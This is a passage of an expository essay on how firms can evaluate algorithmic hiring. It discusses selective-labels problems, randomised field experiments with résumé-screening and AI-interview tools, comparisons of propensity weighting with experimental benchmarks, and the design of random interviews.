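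Even recent theory gives only ranges when decision-makers see information that is missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies how accurate and fair an algorithm can be at the same time, and it gives ranges for this case only under certain ways of scoring errors.

An analyst who wants a single estimate can extrapolate from lenient decision-makers to an imaginary one who would approve everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the quasi-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all white and all Black defendants, including those in jail. They could then compare release rates without the bias from unrecorded differences between the groups. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' decisions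 rather than to differences in risk.

The extrapolation is fairly short in bail, where some judges release almost everyone, but it would be very long in hiring. At the Fortune 500 company, extending the flat relation to a recruiter who passes everyone gives a yield of about 10% for the whole applicant pool. If instead the marginal rate of 7.1% is right and the average of 10.2% applies to the same people, doubling a recruiter's leniency would reduce the yield by about a fifth. If the yield kept falling by a fifth with each further doubling, it would be about 4% for the whole pool, and the yield among rejected applicants would be about 38% of the yield among interviewed ones.

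At roughly that ratio, the exploration model would lose its lead over the recruiters if hidden information accounted for the whole decline. The calculation is crude because it extends a trend far beyond any recruiter's actual pass rate, but it shows that small differences among the few applicants recruiters interview can imply large differences among the many they reject.

Some decision-makers may also have useful private information while others do not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. An average over all the judges would hide the few whose overrides helped. The same could be true of the 54 recruiters, so a flat line through all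 of them does not show that each one lacks private information.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* addresses the problem of monotonicity. It estimates the effect of a proposed policy directly, such as giving decision-makers an algorithm's recommendations or setting them quotas, instead of first estimating an effect for marginal cases. Its central result is that the analyst needs to consider only one judge's decisions at a time, and so doesn't have to assume how two judges would have treated the same defendant. This is more useful to a firm than marginal yields, since the firm wants to know what would happen if it changed its recruiters' decisions in a particular way.

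## Randomised experiments with hiring algorithms

Comparing lenient recruiters with strict ones provides no information about applicants whom every recruiter would reject, so a firm can learn about them only by interviewing some of them. If a coin toss decides which of an algorithm's picks get an interview, the interviewed picks resemble the others on average, in both recorded and unrecorded traits. The analyst can then use their yield to estimate the yield of all the picks, without knowing why recruiters would have rejected them.

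### An experiment on résumé screening

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, ran a randomised experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict from résumé text who would get an offer. Everyone without an offer was labelled a failure in the training data, including people nobody had interviewed.

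The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applications. It estimated that about 800 of these applicants, or 2%, had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Recruiters handled the other half and everyone below the cut-off as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters interviewed about half of the group left to them. In the automatic group, about 80% had an interview and the rest had withdrawn. The 30-point difference consists of applicants whom the algorithm chose and recruiters would have rejected. As with marginal applicants, dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews gives their pass rate, 37%.

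If each group had 400 people, the draw added about 120 interviews and 44 offers. These rounded counts imply a standard error of about nine points on the extra interviewees' pass rate, because subtracting one group's totals from the other's also picks up chance differences among the people recruiters would have interviewed anyway. Cowgill reports that the extra interviewees were 14% more likely to pass than people whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. That advantage is uncertain with a sample this small, but the evidence is much clearer that the recruiters were turning away people with a good chance of passing.

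The extra candidates accepted 87% of their offers, which Cowgill puts at 15% above the control group's rate in one place and 18% in another. They were 12% less likely to show evidence of competing offers. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more code per day than other hires. Interviewers rated them higher on cultural fit and leadership but no higher on general aptitude.

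The latest draft dates from March 2020 and leaves some results blank, such as the advantage over candidates whom only the recruiters chose. Cowgill's CV of May 2026 does not list the paper among selected publications or work under review. The experiment also tested only half of what replacing recruiters with the algorithm would involve, because it gave interviews to candidates the algorithm rated highly but never took one away from a candidate it rated poorly.

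The experiment offers rare evidence on whether recruiters know things about applicants that an algorithm doesn't. Recruiters rated the applicants in the automatic group from 1 to 5 before the interviews. The ratings predicted who would pass, but they added nothing once the regression included the algorithm's score. This supports assuming selection on observables at a firm whose data include the full text of résumés. However, the recruiters knew that the algorithm had chosen these applicants, and they seem to have deferred to it. Excluding applicants who withdrew, they agreed with 85% of its choices, compared with 60% when they did not know what it had chosen.

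### Why inconsistent recruiters help

Cowgill's theory explains how an algorithm trained on recruiters' decisions can do better than the recruiters, rather than copy their mistakes, if the recruiters are inconsistent.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two kinds of applicant. The stronger kind would pass an interview 30% of the time and the weaker kind 10%. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker kind but sometimes chooses the stronger kind because of mood or fatigue. The algorithm always picks the kind that received more offers in the past. The table shows 100 past decisions by recruiters who differ in how often they choose the stronger kind.

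| Recruiter chooses stronger kind | Offers to stronger kind | Offers to weaker kind | Recruiter's pass rate | Algorithm's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 3 | 9 | 12% | 10% |
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 14% | 10% |
| 30% | 9 | 7 | 16% | 30% |
| 40% | 12 | 6 | 18% | 30% |

The algorithm learns to prefer the stronger kind of candidate only if the recruiter chose that kind more than 25% of the time. Below that, it does worse than the recruiter, because it repeats the recruiter's bias without the exceptions. The threshold falls as the difference between the two kinds grows.

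Weighting removes this threshold. At 20%, the six offers to the stronger kind came from 20 interviews and the eight to the weaker kind came from 80. Dividing offers by interviews for each kind gives the correct rates, 30% and 10%. Weighting still requires some inconsistency to supply common support. It also requires selection on observables, which Cowgill's model assumes by treating any influence on the recruiter beyond the recorded facts as noise.

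Cowgill (2019) concludes in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that decisions by experts may make poor training data because experts are too consistent. An algorithm may also predict past decisions worst at the firms where it could improve them most. In the experiment, the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters had usually, but not always, rejected. Many of them had graduated from less prestigious universities or had no referral.

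### Newer field experiments

*Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2023) also tested how applicants are chosen, in a registered trial with Lead for Ghana, a non-profit that recruits teaching fellows. Applicants answer six open questions, an evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 6, and those who average at least 3 go on to in-depth interviews. The researchers randomly assigned each application to be scored by an evaluator alone, by an evaluator who also saw scores from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, by an evaluator who saw both GPT-4's scores and its reasons, or by GPT-4 alone.

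Awuah and colleagues report that hiring success was 11 percentage points, or 73%, higher with GPT-4 alone than with evaluators alone, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 26%. Showing evaluators the model's scores did not help, because the evaluators disregarded them. In their registration, the researchers hoped for at least 400 applications, or 100 per group. At that size, an 11-point gain would be only about two standard errors from zero.

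*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether human recruiters choose better applicants when they can read a report on an interview conducted by software. The interviews ran on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the authors work. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview and were randomly assigned to recruiters who saw the report or recruiters who did not. Hiring managers who did not know which group applicants came from then interviewed those shortlisted. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a gap of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5.

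The second experiment began with 34,493 applicants for one job, but each group had only 35 places on its shortlist. The managers passed about 19 of the 35 finalists from the AI-interview group and 12 of the 35 from the other group, a gap of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8. The comparison is imprecise despite the large pool because only the finalists have outcomes.

Aka and colleagues also report larger gains, of 28.7 and 26.2 points, from a doubly robust estimator that adjusts for the finalists' résumé scores. The firm wants to know how the reports changed the pass rate, which the unadjusted figures measure. Recruiters who saw the reports chose people with weaker résumés and stronger skills, so holding résumé scores equal removes part of the reports' effect.

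The largest recent experiment, reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), tested AI interviewers at a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. Applicants who had passed an initial screen were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Zhao and Wei count 67,056 randomised applications, including 53,660 in the direct comparison of AI with human interviewers.

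Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Job starts were 18% higher in the AI group, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher. The later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

This experiment doesn't test which applicants an algorithm should select, but it matters for estimates from old records. The two groups were alike on average, and recruiters made more offers to one of them only because the interview was different. The outcome Y in a firm's files therefore depends on the interview used at the time. If a firm changes its interviews while adopting a screening algorithm, it can't expect the yields estimated from its old records to hold for either human or algorithmic screening.

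### Whether weighted estimates match randomised ones

The most useful test of inverse-propensity weighting in hiring would estimate an algorithm's yield from records, then compare that estimate with the yield from interviewing a random sample of the algorithm's picks. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Cowgill's experiment could have included one, by using the company's earlier interviews to predict the 37%, but the draft reports no such prediction.

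Economists have run many comparisons of this kind in other fields. The classic is *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986). It used a 1970s US programme that gave temporary jobs to disadvantaged workers chosen at random, so the effect on earnings was known. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard adjustments of the time. The estimates varied widely and often differed from the experimental result.

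Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, tried propensity scores on a subset of the men in the programme. The experiment showed that these men gained $1,794 in annual earnings. Comparing them directly with the people in one of the surveys gave a loss of $15,205, because the people surveyed were much better off to begin with. Matching or grouping people by propensity score brought most estimates within a few hundred dollars of the experiment. Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, showed that these results depended heavily on which men and covariates the analyst included.

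*LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalyses LaLonde's job-training data. When the comparison is restricted to people with good common support, modern methods give largely similar estimates. But the same methods also estimate large effects on 1975 earnings, which the training could not have affected. So agreement among weighting, regression and doubly robust estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right.

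A firm could run a similar check on its own records if every applicant takes a test when applying. The analyst can leave the test score out of the propensity model, weight the interviewees among the algorithm's picks, and see whether their average score matches that of all the picks. A mismatch would show that the other covariates can't substitute for the score, which recruiters may have acted on.

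In a larger comparison, from advertising, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (*Close Enough?*, 2023) tried to recover the results of 663 randomised experiments at Facebook from data on users who had and had not seen the adverts. They had more than 5,000 recorded features per user. For outcomes early in the buying process, the median increase due to adverts was 29% in the experiments. The better of two estimation methods, a relative of the doubly robust estimator, gave 83%. For purchases and other late outcomes, the figures were 5% and 24%. The estimates were in the right direction but three to five times too large.

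If weighting exaggerated the supervised model's lead at the Fortune 500 company by the same factor, the model's yield would be about 14% to 17% instead of 32%, still above the recruiters' 10%. The factor may not carry over to hiring. Hidden selection could well be weaker there, because a recruiter reads a form for half a minute, whereas Facebook's system uses fresh and detailed information about each user. But recruiters also interview very few people, which makes common support harder to achieve. The nearest comparison to hiring is probably Kozodoi and colleagues' set of randomly approved loans, where weighting barely improved on the uncorrected estimate.

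### What changes when the algorithm goes live

Even a perfect estimate from records can be a poor forecast, because the firm has a limited number of jobs to fill. The supervised model's 32% yield implied about 728 hires from 2,275 interviews, but the company made only about 232 hires, which would have taken about 725 interviews at that yield. If managers had still held 2,275 interviews, the yield would have stayed near 10% however good the candidates were.

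Limited vacancies can distort a randomised experiment too. Suppose a firm interviews ten candidates for one vacancy. Each candidate the recruiters pick has a 10% chance of being good enough, and each candidate the algorithm picks has a 30% chance. The firm fills the job if anyone is good enough, choosing at random if several are.

| Arrangement | Yield of recruiters' picks | Yield of algorithm's picks |
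|---|---|---|
| No limit on hires | 10% | 30% |
| One vacancy, five picks from each side | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| One vacancy, all ten picks from one side | 6.5% | 9.7% |

An experiment that mixes the algorithm's and the recruiters' picks in one opening would find a gap of 9.5 points, partly because the algorithm's candidates take the job from the recruiters' candidates. Handing whole openings to the algorithm would raise the yield by only 3.2 points, since its candidates would then compete with one another. The firm's real gain is filling the job 97% of the time instead of 65%. It has to randomise openings instead of applicants to measure that gain.

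Lead for Ghana has a limited number of fellowships and gives them to the highest scorers, so some of GPT-4's 11-point advantage may have come at the expense of applicants in the other groups. Cowgill's company avoided this problem because it made an offer to anyone who passed.

Employees of a firm that has adopted an algorithm will know about it, and may also change their behaviour. The evidence on how they respond is mixed. Cowgill's recruiters deferred to the software, but Lead for Ghana's evaluators ignored it. The interviewers in Cowgill's experiment and the hiring managers in *Better Together* did not know how a candidate had been chosen, so those experiments isolate the quality of the choices.

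In the second experiment on micro1, 75% of applicants invited to the AI interview, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, did not complete it. Recorded characteristics such as education, experience and résumé score explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 22.4% of those who had completed the interview reported a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who had not. Aka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that completers were searching harder for work, an unrecorded difference that would violate the assumption of selection on observables.

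In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomised more than 3,000 applicants to different interview formats. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring a recorded interview evaluated by software cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to leave. A yield calculated from the old applicant pool would therefore not apply to those who remained.

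Applicants also sort themselves when they can choose their interviewer. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of those offered a choice took the AI interviewer, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a human interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* concludes that firms lose when they offer this choice and then ignore what applicants' choices reveal about them.

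The meaning of the covariates can also change. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2025), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, find that when applicants write with generative AI, screening errors can rise or fall, depending on whether experts gain more from the tools than other applicants do. Among those who completed the AI interview on micro1, about 21% listed at least one required skill on their résumé in which they could not show any proficiency. If such claims become more common, the same words on a résumé will predict less than they did in the Fortune 500 company's records from 2016 to 2019. In August 2026, Ali and colleagues registered *AI Integration in Hiring*, a trial that trains some applicants in AI skills and uses AI to screen some CVs.

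Firms may respond by collecting new information. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler found in *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring* that survey measures of behaviour markedly improved predictions about microfinance loan officers. Weighting old records can't evaluate an algorithm that relies on such measures, because the records don't contain them.

Finally, adopting an algorithm removes the inconsistency in human decisions that made the old records useful. A fixed rule gives every applicant a propensity of either 0 or 1, so after a few years of automatic screening the firm has no data for evaluating the next algorithm.

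### Interviewing a random share

A firm can solve this problem cheaply by interviewing some applicants at random and recording each applicant's probability of selection. The analyst then knows the weights instead of having to estimate them. Selection on observables holds by design, because a random number doesn't depend on anything a recruiter noticed, and common support holds for every applicant whose probability of selection is above zero.

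If the firm interviews 100 people drawn at random from an algorithm's picks, everyone has the same weight, so the estimated yield is the share hired. If the true yield is 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 20% from the recruiters' 10%. At the Fortune 500 company, 100 interviews would have been about 4% of those held in the later period, or six a month.

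Detecting smaller differences takes more interviews. To separate the supervised model's 32% from the exploration model's 27% by two standard errors, the firm would need about 660 random interviews for each model. A sample of 100 would be more useful if drawn from the exploration model's 553 Black and Hispanic picks, because the records give almost no information about their yield.

The firm can save interviews by using the outcomes it already has. In the four-type example, the recruiters interviewed 18 of the algorithm's 100 picks and the firm hired six. If the firm interviews 20 of the other 82, chosen at random, each of the 82 has a 20/82 chance of selection, so each interviewee gets a weight of 4.1. Three hires among the 20 would count as 12.3, and the estimated yield would be (6 + 12.3) / 100, or 18.3%, with a standard error of about six points. The estimate does not depend on whether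 the eight interviewees of type B resembled the 72 whom the recruiters rejected.

Drawing from all rejected applicants would be less efficient. Of 100 people drawn from the 37,672 whom the Fortune 500 company's recruiters rejected in the later period, only about six would be among a given algorithm's picks. But giving everyone a small chance of being drawn lets the firm evaluate algorithms it has not yet built. A sensible design therefore gives the current algorithm's picks a high chance and everyone else a low one. The weights differ between applicants, but the firm knows them exactly.

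Outside hiring, Lihong Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) checked estimates from this kind of record in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-Bandit-Based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They used records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors, to estimate how often people would click under several new algorithms. The estimates agreed closely with live tests.

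Recruiters must not be able to veto the random interviews, because a veto would let their private judgement affect who is interviewed. Interviewers should not know which candidates were chosen at random. The firm should also record who withdraws before the interview, as about a fifth of the applicants did in Cowgill's experiment, and decide in advance whether to include them in the analysis.

Cowgill notes that some people regard deliberate randomisation as taboo or unethical. A firm can weaken that objection by adding the random interviews to its usual ones, so that nobody loses an interview because of the randomisation.
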